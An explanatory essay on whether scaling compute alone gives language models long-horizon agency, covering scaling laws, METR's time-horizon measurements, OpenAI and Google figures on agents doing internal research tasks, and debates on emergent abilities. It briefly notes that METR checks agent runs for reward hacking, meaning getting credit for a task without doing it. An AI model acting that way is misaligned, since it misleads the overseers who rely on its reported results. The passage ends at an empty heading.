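# Whether Scale Alone Gives Language Models Long-Horizon Agency, and What That Means for When AI Takes Over AI Research

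## The question and the ideas it rests on

A large language model is a program that predicts how a text will continue. It is a neural network, which means its behaviour depends on billions of adjustable numbers. Most people know these models as chatbots, but a model given a set of tools can also work as an agent, searching files, writing and running programs, and choosing each next step based on the results. The best agents now complete pieces of AI research that take a human expert hours or days, according to *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026). But a research project usually runs for months, and completing one requires choosing a direction, abandoning it if it fails, and catching mistakes made months earlier.

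Forecasters disagree about what AI systems still need before they can work at that length. Some expect the ability to emerge if developers keep training current kinds of language models with more compute, the arithmetic done to build and run a model. Others think new research has to come first. That research might supply an ingredient that present methods lack and that no amount of compute could replace, or it might only reduce the compute those methods need to an amount developers can afford.

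Forecasts of when AI will take over AI research depend on whether scale alone is enough. If it is, forecasters mainly need to estimate supply: how many chips factories will make, how soon data centres will have power, and how long investors will keep paying. These change slowly and partly in public view, so an outsider can put rough years on them. If an ingredient is missing, somebody has to discover it, which could happen next spring or in fifteen years, and chip counts give little guidance about when. AI makes the discovery even harder to forecast, because agents too weak to run a research programme may still speed up the people who do. The wait would then depend partly on how good the agents have already become.

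### How a text predictor becomes an agent

Developers build models in stages. The details differ between companies, but the order is much the same. *Agentic Large Language Models* (van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues, 2026) sets out this order for graduate students.

Pretraining comes first. Developers gather trillions of tokens (words or pieces of words) from web pages, books and computer code, and remove duplicates and junk. They feed the rest through a network whose parameters, the adjustable numbers, start out random. At each point in the text, the network assigns a probability to every token that might come next. The training procedure then adjusts the parameters slightly to raise the probability of the token that actually comes next. Nobody has to label the data, because the text itself supplies the correct next token. Grammar, facts and some of the reasoning behind what people write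 all help with prediction, so the network learns them.

The usual measure of success is the pretraining loss, or log-perplexity. It is the average, over text that the model has not seen, of the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to each correct token:

loss = −(1/n) × [log P(token 1) + log P(token 2) + … + log P(token n)]

The model assigns each token a probability based on the tokens before it. A lower loss means better predictions, and a model with a loss of 2 is on average as uncertain as if it were choosing among about seven equally likely tokens (e² ≈ 7.4).

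A model fresh from pretraining does little reliably except continue text. Given a question, it may well add more questions, as a web page might. To make it useful, developers train it on examples of instructions and good responses, including examples of calling a tool. They then collect judgements, from people or from another model, about which of two answers is better, and train the model towards the preferred answers. For mathematics and programming, they also use reinforcement learning on verifiable tasks. The model attempts a problem many times, an automatic checker marks each attempt, for example by running a program's tests or comparing a number with the known answer, and training makes the steps that led to a pass more likely. This method bears directly on long tasks because a single attempt can run to a great many steps with one mark at the end.

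Van Duijn and colleagues list as an open question whether a model's knowledge comes mostly from pretraining, with later training merely finding a good interface to it. If so, later training is elicitation, meaning that it draws out abilities the model already has. This affects what "scale alone" means. Scale includes spending ten times more on a known kind of reinforcement learning, but inventing a new kind of training signal counts as research. Much of what developers do every week, such as writing new practice problems for the checker to mark, falls in between, so two forecasters could agree about everything that happened and still disagree about whether scale was enough.

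Even after all this training, a model only turns text into more text, and it keeps nothing from one call to the next. The scaffold (the textbook calls it a "harness") makes it an agent. It is ordinary software that sends the model a prompt, reads the reply, carries out any action in it, and puts the result into the next prompt. If the job is to repair a faulty program, the scaffold sends the complaint and a list of available tools. The model replies with brief reasoning and a request to open a file, and the scaffold returns the file's contents. The model then proposes a change, and the scaffold applies it and runs the tests. If any tests fail, the scaffold sends back the error messages and the model tries something else. This loop continues until the model signals that the job is done or the budget runs out. Over a long job, the record outgrows the amount of text the model can take in at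 once, so the scaffold also has to keep notes, shorten the history and bring back the parts that matter.

Long-horizon agency is the ability to pursue a goal through many dependent steps, noticing and repairing errors, without human help. Long tasks are hard because errors compound. An agent that gets each step right 99 per cent of the time, and never repairs a mistake, will finish a hundred-step job only 37 per cent of the time. At 95 per cent per step, the figure is below 1 per cent. These figures don't apply to an agent that corrects its own mistakes, so much of the dispute is about whether models do this. The sceptical essay *A Bear Case* uses a similar standard, under which genuine agency means staying on target even after the task has grown very complex relative to the patterns the model memorised. Researchers track progress with the time horizon, which is the length of task, measured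 in human working time, that a model completes at a stated success rate.

### Compute and scaling laws

Developers count training compute in floating-point operations, or FLOP, which are single arithmetic steps such as an addition or a multiplication. Van Duijn and colleagues estimate it as six times the number of parameters times the number of training tokens. The factor is six because each token takes about two operations per parameter on the forward pass through the network and four on the backward pass, which computes the corrections to the parameters. GPT-3, which OpenAI announced in 2020, had 175 billion parameters and trained on about 300 billion tokens, so its training took roughly 3 × 10²³ operations. People compare numbers this large in orders of magnitude, or factors of ten. Two orders of magnitude above GPT-3 is 3 × 10²⁵.

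A scaling law is a formula that researchers fit to measurements of many models and that links the loss to the compute. Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, trained models with up to 1.5 billion parameters. With model size and data in the right balance, they found, the loss falls in proportion to compute raised to the power −0.05. The trend held across eight orders of magnitude of compute, and the network's shape (many thin layers or a few wide ones) made little difference. For a model that starts with a loss of 3.0, extra compute would buy the following:

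| Training compute | Loss | Equally likely tokens to choose among |
|---|---|---|
| Starting amount | 3.00 | 20 |
| 10 times | 2.67 | 14.5 |
| 100 times | 2.38 | 10.8 |
| 1,000 times | 2.12 | 8.4 |

Each tenfold increase in compute cuts the remaining loss by about 11 per cent, so halving the loss takes about a million times as much compute. The gains are dependable, but each one takes far more compute than the last.

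A pure power law cannot run for ever, because human writing is partly unpredictable even to a perfect reader. In 2022 Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, fitted a formula with a floor to more than 400 models. van Duijn and colleagues give it as

loss = 1.69 + 406.4 / N^0.34 + 410.7 / D^0.28

where N is the number of parameters and D the number of training tokens. For DeepMind's own model, Chinchilla, with 70 billion parameters and 1.4 trillion tokens, this comes to about 1.94. A hundred times the compute, spent on ten times the parameters and ten times the text, would bring it to about 1.81. That is a fall of only 6 per cent in the total, yet it removes half of everything above the floor. The same rule brings data into the argument, since a hundredfold rise in compute needs roughly ten times as much text. Better methods can also do the work of extra chips, and forecasters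 therefore often count effective compute, which is physical compute multiplied by algorithmic efficiency.

The scaling hypothesis holds that applying more compute and data to known methods will produce the abilities AI still lacks. The idea predates language-model agents. In *The Bitter Lesson*, Sutton (2019) concluded from seventy years of AI research that general methods that exploit computation end up far ahead of methods that build in human knowledge. A year later, the curves of Kaplan and colleagues quantified this lesson for language models. After GPT-3 came out, Gwern (2020) described a strong form of the hypothesis in *The Scaling Hypothesis*, in which ever more sophisticated behaviour emerges as developers enlarge a suitable network. He contrasted it with a weak form, in which people must still find the right algorithms piece by piece before scaling them.

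The curves predict loss but not abilities. Rushing and Gomez-Lavin (2024) make this point in *Is the Scaling Hypothesis Falsifiable?*, where they use "weak" and "strong" differently from Gwern. Their weak version holds only that the loss falls as a power of compute, which is testable. Their strong version holds that new abilities appear as the loss falls. They consider it untestable in its present form because nobody states in advance which ability will appear or when. The claim about long-horizon agency is easier to test because it names the ability. But unless its defenders also name an amount of compute, they can answer every failure by asking for ten times more.

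Small changes in loss may still matter. Gwern gives the example of a sentence in which Janelle eats ice cream because "she" likes sweet things. A model that always gets the pronoun right beats one that guesses between "he" and "she" by less than 0.02 bits per character, a small fraction of the total, though any human reader would notice the difference. On this argument, most of what remains to learn late in training consists of such cases. Abilities may also seem to appear more suddenly than they do. van Duijn and colleagues report work from 2023 that traces many apparent jumps to all-or-nothing scoring. In the hundred-step job above, for example, a gradual rise in reliability per step from 95 to 99 per cent increases the share of finished jobs from almost none to more than a third.

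### Three claims to keep apart

Arguments about AI taking over AI research often combine three claims: that scale alone gives language models long-horizon agency, that this agency is enough to do research, and that research by AI leads to far stronger systems. Any one of these claims could be false even if the other two are true.

Someone who believes that scale alone produces long-horizon agents may still not expect them soon, because the necessary compute may cost more than anyone will pay. *From AGI to ASI* (2026), a paper on the routes from human-level to superhuman AI, leaves open whether enough gains in quantity produce a leap in quality. It puts more weight on whether scaling can continue long enough, since money, technology and natural resources would also have to grow by many orders of magnitude.

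An agent might also work alone for a month on a clearly described engineering job and still pick poor research questions because it lacks research taste, the skill of choosing which experiments are worth the compute they use. Conversely, agents with modest time horizons and nothing like full agency could do a large share of the work if people do the planning and assign short, checkable tasks. The changeover point comes only when AI systems rather than people conduct most AI research, including choosing what to try. Keeping research going without people is a lower threshold than doing it better than people could.

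Chan and colleagues describe how AI-run research might then lead to far stronger systems. Better AI systems amount to a larger and faster research workforce, which in turn produces better AI systems. Chan and colleagues concentrate on software, because an improved model can start work on its successor almost at once, whereas improved chips have to wait for factories. They also name four frictions that could slow or stop the loop. First, discoveries get harder as the easy ones run out, and extra researchers duplicate one another's work. Second, experiments use up compute and training uses up data, however many researchers there are. Third, some tasks may resist automation and hold up all the rest. Fourth, some processes take time, especially long training runs.

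The belief that scale is enough can fit with the belief that AI systems that do research will transform the field, though people sometimes see a contradiction because, if scale were everything, those systems would have nothing to discover. More compute might carry present methods as far as agents that can do research, and those agents might then find methods that use compute far better. But the more strictly someone holds that compute determines ability, whatever the method, the less they can expect from clever agents working with a fixed stock of chips.

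## How long-horizon ability is measured and how fast it is growing

Testing claims about long-horizon agency requires a way to measure it, and ordinary AI tests measure it poorly. *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) gives the example of MMLU, a large multiple-choice exam across many subjects. GPT-3 scored 44 per cent on it and GPT-4 scored 86. Since 2024 every leading model has scored between 88 and 93, close to the practical maximum, because about 6.5 per cent of the questions contain errors. Researchers then write a harder exam, but they can't say how much harder it is, so the old and new scores can't be combined into one trend.

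METR, a non-profit in Berkeley, California, that evaluates AI models, introduced the time horizon in March 2025. This measure uses human working time as a common scale for long-horizon ability, and many forecasts of AI-run research now start from it.

### From human working times to a horizon

METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes its collection of software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity tasks, each with clear instructions and a result that a program can grade. The easiest, according to Second Thoughts' *Finally, A Way to Measure AI Progress; Everyone's Misreading It*, are 66 single-step tasks that take a software developer between 1 and 30 seconds. Lee describes two tasks that are among the hardest. One, which takes people about eight hours, is to speed up a program that tests share-trading strategies on past data, without losing any of its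 functions. The other, which takes about 30 hours, is to repair the control software of a wheeled robot that keeps slipping off its path.

METR then estimates how long each task takes people. It hires professionals with about five years' experience on average, generally gives them the same instructions and tools as the AI agents, and asks them to work as fast as they can. It takes the geometric mean of the successful times, so that one very slow attempt has less influence. If one person takes one hour and another takes four, the task counts as two hours long. Where METR has no reliable times, it uses experts' estimates or the times of its own quality checkers.

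METR tries each new model on a small practice set, chooses a scaffold that suits the model, and fixes failures unrelated to ability. The model then makes six independent attempts at every task in a separate test set. Software and human reviewers check the results for reward hacking, which here means getting credit for a task without doing it.

Finally, METR fits a logistic curve, an S-shaped curve that predicts the chance of success from the logarithm of the human time. One way to write it is

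P(success) = 1 / (1 + (t / h)^β)

where t is the time a person needs, h is the model's 50% horizon, and β sets how quickly success falls off as tasks get longer. At t = h the fraction is exactly one half. The 80% horizon is the task length at which the curve passes 80 per cent, which works out at h divided by 4^(1/β).

Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview has a 50% horizon of about 16 hours and an 80% horizon of about four hours, which makes β equal to 1. The curve then predicts success on 94% of one-hour tasks and 33% of 32-hour tasks. It also predicts a 99% horizon of about ten minutes, but METR does not publish horizons at that level. Measuring them would require many more tasks, and a few faulty tasks could distort the result.

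A 16-hour horizon refers to tasks that take people about 16 hours. Agents usually finish several times faster, partly because they often write a program in one go. A model with a two-hour horizon succeeds about half the time on two-hour tasks overall, but its chance varies from task to task. METR gives the example of GPT-5, whose horizon at the time was about two and a quarter hours. On tasks of between 90 minutes and three hours, it always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. A task counts as long only if its steps depend on each other, so METR treats a thousand separate one-hour mathematics problems as a one-hour task done a thousand times.

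### From two seconds to sixteen hours

Lee's account and METR's own estimates together give this series. The GPT models and o1 come from OpenAI, and the Claude models from Anthropic.

| Model | Release | 50% horizon | Confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 2019 | 2 seconds | – |
| GPT-3.5 | 2022 | 30 seconds | – |
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 3.5 minutes | 1.6 to 6.9 minutes |
| o1 | December 2024 | 40 minutes | – |
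| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | 1 hour | 32 minutes to 1.8 hours |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 3.6 hours | 2 to 8 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 5.3 hours | 2.8 to 12 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 12 hours | 5.3 to 66 hours |
| Claude Mythos Preview (early version) | Spring 2026 | at least 16 hours | 8.5 to 55 hours |

In January 2026 METR revised its estimates, enlarging its task collection from 170 tasks to 228 and raising the number of tasks of eight hours or more from 14 to 31. The estimated doubling time of the horizon since 2019 stayed at about 196 days, but the estimate for the period since 2023 fell from 165 days to 131, and the estimate for the period since 2024 fell from 109 days to 89. Doubling every 196 days means growth of about 3.6 times a year, while doubling every 131 days means about 7 times and every 89 days about 17 times.

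On the new tasks, the estimates for the same two early versions of GPT-4 fell by 35 and 57 per cent, while those for GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.5 rose by 55 and 11 per cent. Lowering the early estimates and raising the recent ones makes the measured growth faster. METR thinks the new tasks probably have a slightly different spread of difficulty, so the measured growth rate depends partly on which tasks are included. The estimates at the top of the scale are also the least certain, because METR had timed people on only 5 of the 31 long tasks and estimated the times for the rest.

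The same proportional increase in human time may not represent the same increase in difficulty everywhere on the scale. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, re-analysed results for 26 AI systems on the 228 tasks without assuming that difficulty for AI rises steadily with the logarithm of human time. He found that it hardly rises between 2 and 30 minutes. Going from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold gains.

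Models crossed that easy stretch between 2023 and the end of 2024, which could explain part of the faster growth since 2023. It can't explain all of it, because growth stayed fast afterwards. Time horizons rose from 40 minutes for o1 to 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, a little over four doublings in fourteen months, or one about every 100 days. Even if the true figure for Opus 4.6 were 5.3 hours, the bottom of its interval, the doubling time would be about 143 days.

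The series shows how fast the horizon grew, but not what caused the growth. Newer models generally had more compute, but they also had newer training methods, and METR often gave them a different scaffold. In *Misplaced panic over AI progress*, Marcus credits much of the recent advance to tools around the model, such as programs that run and check its code.

### Where the measurement runs out

By early 2026 the best models were close to exhausting METR's tasks, leaving few that they failed, which are needed to find a model's limit. *Revisiting a prediction ten months early*, a Planned Obsolescence post by an author who works at METR, reports that Claude Opus 4.6 solved 14 of 19 software tasks of more than eight hours at least some of the time, and four of them reliably. Joel Becker of METR told Lee that adding or removing a single task could have moved the estimate for Opus 4.6, then 14.5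 hours, to 8 or 20 hours.

METR added Claude Mythos Preview in May 2026 and warned that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks. The result spread quickly, as Faster, Please!'s *AI can do the work. Companies still aren't sure they trust it* recounts, and some commentators took it as a sign that AI was taking off. Marcus objected that a 50 per cent success rate is a low bar, and pointed out that the same tasks still leave plenty of room to measure improvement at success rates of 80 per cent or above.

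Longer tasks would fix the problem at the 50 per cent success threshold, but they are expensive. Lee reports that METR pays its human testers at least $50 an hour, so timing one person on one 160-hour task would cost at least $8,000. Few experienced programmers could take several weeks away from their jobs to do it.

METR published an update on 20 November 2026. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) state in the full title of *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that these abilities are also getting harder to measure. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarises a report in *MIT Technology Review*, METR added far longer and more open-ended tasks and found that some abilities were still growing exponentially. Models did less well on work that required judgement. METR asked them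 to design new tests of AI, but its staff considered none of the designs useful, and the models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

### Carrying the line forward

Many forecasts use one month of work, about 167 hours, as a milestone. Going from 16 hours to 167 requires about 3.4 doublings (log₂(167/16)), which would take about 440 days at 131 days per doubling, or about 665 days at 196. If the count starts on 8 May 2026, when METR published the Mythos estimate, the horizon would reach a month in late July 2027 at the faster rate and in early March 2028 at the slower one. With an 89-day doubling time, the date would be March 2027.

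The starting point matters as much as the growth rate. If the horizon doubles every 131 days, a true horizon of 8.5 hours in May 2026 would reach one month in November 2027, and a true horizon of 55 hours would reach it in the first days of December 2026. METR's interval therefore allows for a month-long horizon before the end of 2026.

People who follow the field have filled the gap with other estimates. In January 2026, the METR author at Planned Obsolescence predicted that the best model would reach about 24 hours by the end of the year, then raised this to more than 100 a month or so later. Getting from 16 hours in May to 100 by the end of December requires a doubling every 90 days, almost exactly the rate since 2024. Benjamin Todd, the founder of the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, used Anthropic's internal capability index, a single score combining many benchmarks, to estimate that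 the strongest available models could complete tasks of 30 to 40 hours.

*METR Time Horizons*, an essay on the January revision, predicts that growth will return to a slower rate in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning takes up a sizeable share of compute spending. It argues that developers can increase this share very quickly only while it is small.

### What agents manage inside OpenAI and Google

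Two companies have published figures on the work that their own researchers give to agents. The first was OpenAI, in *Research acceleration* (6 September 2026). OpenAI used an automated classifier to judge whether agents had succeeded at the tasks researchers gave them, excluded cases with an uncertain outcome, and grouped the tasks by the estimated time a person would need. Success rates generally rose between January and July, but more than half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks needed at least one human intervention.

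In the November sequel, OpenAI's *Research acceleration*, the company reported how often agents finished without help. Between March and October the estimated rate rose from 23 to 46 per cent on tasks of two to four hours, and from 13 to 35 per cent on tasks of four to eight hours. METR's formula can turn these rates into horizons if the middle of each band (2.8 and 5.7 hours, on a logarithmic scale) stands for all the tasks in it:

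| | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Success on 2–4 hour tasks | 23% | 46% |
| Success on 4–8 hour tasks | 13% | 35% |
| 50% horizon, by METR's formula | 51 minutes | 2 hours 13 minutes |
| 80% horizon, by METR's formula | 13 minutes | 16 minutes |

On this rough calculation, the 50% horizon doubled about every five months, which is between METR's two main rates, while the 80% horizon barely changed. The 80% horizon is much less certain because it is far shorter than any task in the calculation. If agents had succeeded on 32 per cent of the longer tasks in October instead of 35, the 50% horizon would be eight minutes longer, but the 80% horizon would rise from 16 minutes to 28.

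Agents succeeded at 79 per cent of the tasks that involved monitoring training runs, but only 35 per cent of those that involved launching them and 25 per cent of those that involved writing code to run finished models. TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks* adds rates of 69 per cent for communication and 58 per cent for analysis. The report also warns that work that looks finished can contain mistakes that take people considerable effort to correct. The Russian technology site iXBT notes in *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026) that, by OpenAI's account, researchers may have changed what they delegated as the models improved. The figures understate progress if researchers handed over harder work of the same length, and overstate it if they learned to avoid tasks that agents fail.

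Google released a similar chart, covering a single period, with its Gemini 4 Argon model in October. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) concludes that AI has not significantly accelerated the company's AI research from end to end, though AI has begun to automate some parts of the work.

In *The Real World vs the Graphs*, Ramez Naam uses data from OpenAI and Google to argue that METR's benchmark is badly misleading. He puts the 80% horizon on real work at about 16 minutes inside OpenAI and about 9 minutes inside Google. He then estimates how the same companies' models would do on METR's test, using a rule of thumb based on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines many benchmarks. In METR's sample, the 80% horizon doubled with each rise of about five points on the index. His estimates are roughly nine hours for OpenAI and six for Google, which are 33 and 41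 times the real-work figures. Naam adds that the gap is growing, since OpenAI's 80% horizon on real work rose far more slowly from June to October than extrapolations of METR's chart implied.

### Why the two sets of figures differ

Part of the difference comes from whose working time is measured. METR says its task lengths reflect how long the work takes someone with little background, such as a new employee or a freelancer. OpenAI's researchers already know their own code and tools. A specialist like that might finish one of METR's tasks much faster, and Naam reports estimates of up to ten times faster. If the full factor of ten applies, a 16-minute task at OpenAI would be a task of 2 hours 40 minutes on METR's scale. The unexplained gap would then shrink from 33-fold to about threefold at OpenAI, and to about fourfold at Google.

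METR's original tasks also differ from real ones, and Witkin's *Against the METR graph* quotes METR's own list of the differences. A program can mark all the tasks, which leaves less room for open-ended work and value judgements. None involves other agents, few require care with limited resources, and very few penalize mistakes. Witkin concludes that we can learn almost nothing from the results about whether AI will replace large numbers of workers. He also objects that METR timed a small and unrepresentative group of people, but this would shift the whole curve more than it would change its slope. If METR's testers were all twice as slow as typical experts, correcting for this would halve every horizon and leave the doubling time the same.

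Real requests can also fail for reasons that have little to do with length. A researcher may describe the job unclearly or ask for something impossible, or a tool may break. Naam raised OpenAI's figures to allow for such cases. Even a few of them can greatly shorten an 80% horizon. Suppose a model has a 50% horizon of 16 hours and an 80% horizon of four, and then 10 per cent of its tasks become impossible, whatever their length. Its 50% horizon falls to 12.8 hours and its 80% horizon to two. With 15 per cent of tasks impossible, the 80% horizon is one hour. With 20 per cent, the model has no 80% horizon, though its 50% horizon is still 9.6 hours.

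Comparing the 50% horizons avoids much of this problem. The horizon calculated from OpenAI's October figures is 2.2 hours, against at least 16 for Claude Mythos Preview on METR's test, a gap of about sevenfold. But OpenAI's October models were newer. If the horizon on METR's test had kept doubling every 131 days, it would have reached about 37 hours by then, and the gap would be about seventeenfold. The difference in background knowledge could explain most of that gap, but probably not all of it.

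METR had already acknowledged many of these limits. It says that an eight-hour horizon does not mean AI can automate jobs, and that its agents did worse on messier tasks and substantially worse when people judged the work as a whole than when it was scored automatically. It expects horizons to differ by several orders of magnitude between kinds of work, but it has found similar exponential growth in the other fields it has examined. If the gap between benchmark and workplace stays constant, it would delay when AI can do month-long real tasks but not prevent it. A 33-fold gap is about five doublings, which would take a little under two years at 131 days per doubling, or about 2.7 years at 196.

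Whether the gap is constant therefore matters more than its size, and that depends on the reliability required. OpenAI's figures grew almost as fast as the benchmark at 50 per cent reliability but much more slowly at 80 per cent, and the slower growth supports Naam. An agent that succeeds half the time is very useful to a researcher who can check its work in a minute, but even 80 per cent would be too low for a training run that costs millions of dollars and shows its faults only at the end. OpenAI announced in September that it had reached its goal of an "automated research intern", a system that carries out well-defined tasks under human direction, including some that take a skilled researcher a few days. That claim is consistent with a success rate of about a third on tasks of four to eight hours, because an intern has a supervisor who can step in.

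### Tasks that last for months

The benchmark may understate what agents can do when the instructions are precise enough. The METR author at Planned Obsolescence cites agents that wrote a web browser and a compiler (a program that translates code into instructions for a chip), each of which would take a person weeks or months. The results were imperfect, but better than a naive reading of the agents' time horizons would have suggested.

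The same author's explanation is that longer projects are easier to divide. Several people can't sensibly share the work of fixing one failing test, because each step depends on the last, but a team with a good plan would split up a month-long software project anyway. If most long projects are bundles of shorter ones, agents that reliably complete 80-hour tasks could keep projects of any size going, with some agents planning and assigning work to others. The author doubts that this would work fully, because the planning is itself a long task. For example, dividing a six-month project so cleanly that workers need no sense of the whole might take two months. A colleague at METR, named only as Tom in the essay, has proposed measuring a task by how long a large team would need, because that time depends on the steps that cannot run in parallel.

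METR has also tried a measure that does not depend on task length. The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric* describes the "expenditure horizon", the budget at which an AI agent and a human expert achieve the same improvement. The agent is cheaper below that budget and the human above it. METR tested this on a public contest to train a small language model as fast as possible, in which volunteers had cut the time from about 45 minutes to under two minutes. It estimated, with much uncertainty, that people spend about 16 hours, or $2,500, on each further 1% speedup, mostly on ideas that fail.

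Six AI models then worked on the contest alone, with up to $10,000 per run for compute and running costs. Their expenditure horizons ranged from $0 to $3,300. GPT-5's apparent gains turned out to be random noise. The two best models, GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8, improved the speed by about 1 and 1.5 per cent respectively. The contest's maintainer thought about 70 per cent of the models' ideas could in principle go into the project, but found many of them unoriginal.

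## The argument that scale alone is enough

The argument that scale alone is enough depends on four claims. First, more compute lowers a model's loss. Second, a lower loss gives the model abilities that nobody trained it for. Third, one of these abilities is getting each step of a job right more often, and because the chances of success at each step multiply, small gains make much longer jobs possible. Fourth, models are already close enough to long-horizon agency that developers can reach it with the compute they can afford in the next few years.

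### More compute, lower loss

The evidence is strongest for the link between compute and loss. Kaplan and colleagues measured it in language models, and Rushing and Gomez-Lavin cite earlier work on images, text and audio in which loss fell as a power of compute, with exponents between −0.07 and −0.35. Developers stake money on such curves when they compare designs on small models and train only the best one at full size.

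Steady gains in performance can require exponentially more compute, though. When OpenAI introduced o1, a model that works through a problem in writing before answering, it published a chart showing its accuracy on a mathematics competition rising steadily with compute. Forethought's *The Scaling Paradox* points out that the chart's compute axis is logarithmic, so each equal gain in accuracy required multiplying the compute again. Developers can also make a better product with less compute. According to Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025), OpenAI very likely trained GPT-5 on less compute than GPT-4.5 because it was focusing on the later stages of training a smaller model.

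### Lower loss, new abilities

Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, has made the most detailed recent case that a falling loss brings new abilities. In a November 2026 essay for OpenAI, he published the company's pretraining losses, which AI companies normally treat as trade secrets. He measures the loss on a fixed sample of OpenAI's own code that the models have not trained on. In his simplified account, a model acquires its abilities in pretraining, and developers then elicit them with prompting, light further training or reinforcement learning.

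| Log-perplexity | Typical probability given to the correct token | What Pachocki associates with this level |
|---|---|---|
| About 0.99 (GPT-3.5) | 37% | Fluent conversation |
| About 0.91 (GPT-4) | 40% | Useful step-by-step reasoning |
| Below 0.80 | Over 45% | Transformative ability in cybersecurity and mathematics |
| About 0.76 | 47% | Groundbreaking results on open mathematics problems |
| 0.68 to 0.70 (not yet reached) | About 50% | Further transformative abilities, which he does not name |

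The middle column is e raised to the power of minus the loss, assuming natural logarithms. The small step from 40 to 47 per cent has a large effect over a whole text because the probabilities of successive tokens multiply. For a typical passage of 100 tokens, reducing the loss from 0.91 to 0.76 makes the model's probability for the whole passage about three million times higher (e^(100 × 0.15)).

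Rushing and Gomez-Lavin describe the usual explanation of why better prediction should bring new abilities. A network can't memorise every text it might be given, so it has to compress its training text into general patterns, and the best compression would be a model of whatever produced the text. Someone who can do algebra, for example, will predict the next line of a derivation better than someone who only knows what derivations look like. Some direct evidence comes from a network trained on the moves of the board game Othello, which formed an internal model of the board that affected its moves. But this shows only that prediction sometimes produces such a model, not which abilities the next fall in loss will bring.

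Pachocki's example is mathematics. OpenAI had been giving its models open problems for more than a year when it switched to a model with a loss of about 0.76, which began producing groundbreaking results. He thinks a similar jump in pretraining research is conceivable as soon as 2027. The timing fits his account, but Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes the newsletter thezvi, points out that almost everything about the models was improving over the same period, so the lower loss may not have caused the mathematical results. OpenAI's curve is also nearly flat from GPT-4 to GPT-5.2, though the models improved greatly in between.

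The essay does not show that compute alone lowered the loss, either. If the exponent of −0.05 from Kaplan and colleagues held for OpenAI's code, lowering the loss from 0.91 to 0.76 would take about 37 times as much effective compute. It would take more if the loss is nearing a floor, and the exponent for code may be quite different. Some of the increase in effective compute would have come from better methods. Pachocki attributes most of the steep fall in 2026 to long-term research and investment in compute, and a smaller part to automation.

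He also lists four weaknesses of the measure. Companies use different test sets and train on different mixtures of data, so their scores are hard to compare. The loss does not correspond to any task that people want done. It misses advances made outside pretraining, such as step-by-step reasoning, which greatly increases a model's abilities without lowering its loss. And nobody knows how low the loss on this code can go. Pachocki expects that, near the floor, smaller falls will correspond to larger gains in intelligence. He may be right, but this makes his account harder to refute, because he could interpret a slowdown in the curve as a sign that each further fall brings a larger gain.

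Others doubt the measurements themselves. The tokenizer, which splits text into tokens, changed between GPT-4 and GPT-4o, and Mowshowitz reports a concern that the published curve may not correct for this. He also reports that Toby Ord, a researcher at Oxford, suspects the curve's shape is an artefact, though Mowshowitz doubts it. Google DeepMind researchers object that a low perplexity score does not prove accuracy, according to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Pitches Perplexity Score to Set AI Safety Limits*.

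Comparing models from different companies could separate the effect of the loss from the effects of everything else that was changing at OpenAI. Microsoft has reported a loss of 0.819 for its MAI-2 base model on the same test set with the same tokenization, close to the loss of the base model of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. If the loss largely determines what a model can learn to do, the two should have similar abilities after similar later training.

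### Sudden abilities, and whether anyone can predict them

Researchers call an ability emergent if small models lack it and larger ones have it. *Large Language Models and Emergence* (2025) traces this use to a 2022 paper by Wei and colleagues, which described abilities that appeared suddenly and unpredictably as models grew. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) gives one of the 2022 paper's examples, arithmetic with remainders. Small models could not do it, and accuracy began to climb only after training passed about 10²² operations, roughly a thirtieth of the number used to train GPT-3.

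A year later, Schaeffer and colleagues argued that such jumps come mainly from the way researchers score the answers. As Rushing and Gomez-Lavin explain, Schaeffer's team took arithmetic problems on which GPT models seemed to improve suddenly, and scored each answer by how many tokens would have to change to correct it, instead of marking it right or wrong. The jumps disappeared. The team also produced artificial jumps in image-recognition models by choosing a harsher score. Similarly, in the hundred-step job described earlier, steady gains on each step make the ability to finish the whole job seem to appear suddenly.

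For long tasks, however, the harsh score is often the one that matters. A training run with one fatal mistake in its settings fails, even if the agent got everything else right. *Why are LLMs' abilities emergent?* (2025) makes the related point that a score needs to be interpreted against actual mastery of the task. It also reports a definition by Du and colleagues that drops the requirement that an ability appear suddenly. They call an ability emergent if models with a higher pretraining loss lack it and models with a lower loss have it, which is close to Pachocki's view.

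Lu and colleagues attribute supposedly emergent abilities to memory, knowledge of language, and in-context learning (the use of examples in the prompt). On this account, scale still matters because larger models learn better from a prompt, but there is less reason to expect wholly new kinds of ability to keep appearing.

Rushing and Gomez-Lavin's main objection is that nobody can test the strong scaling hypothesis in advance, and it also applies to Pachocki. He writes that it was not at all clear beforehand which abilities would appear at which loss, and he does not know what to expect between losses of 0.68 and 0.70. He specifies a loss but not the ability that should appear at it, so almost no result could disprove his prediction.

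The work on scoring suggests a way to make testable predictions. If the reliability of each small part of a job improves smoothly with model size, a forecaster can measure it in several models of increasing size, extend the curve, and calculate the size at which models should start to succeed at the whole job. Rushing and Gomez-Lavin similarly recommend that researchers register their predictions beforehand and use both kinds of score. For long-horizon agency, the calculation requires a formula that connects reliability per step to the length of a job.

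### Small gains, long tasks

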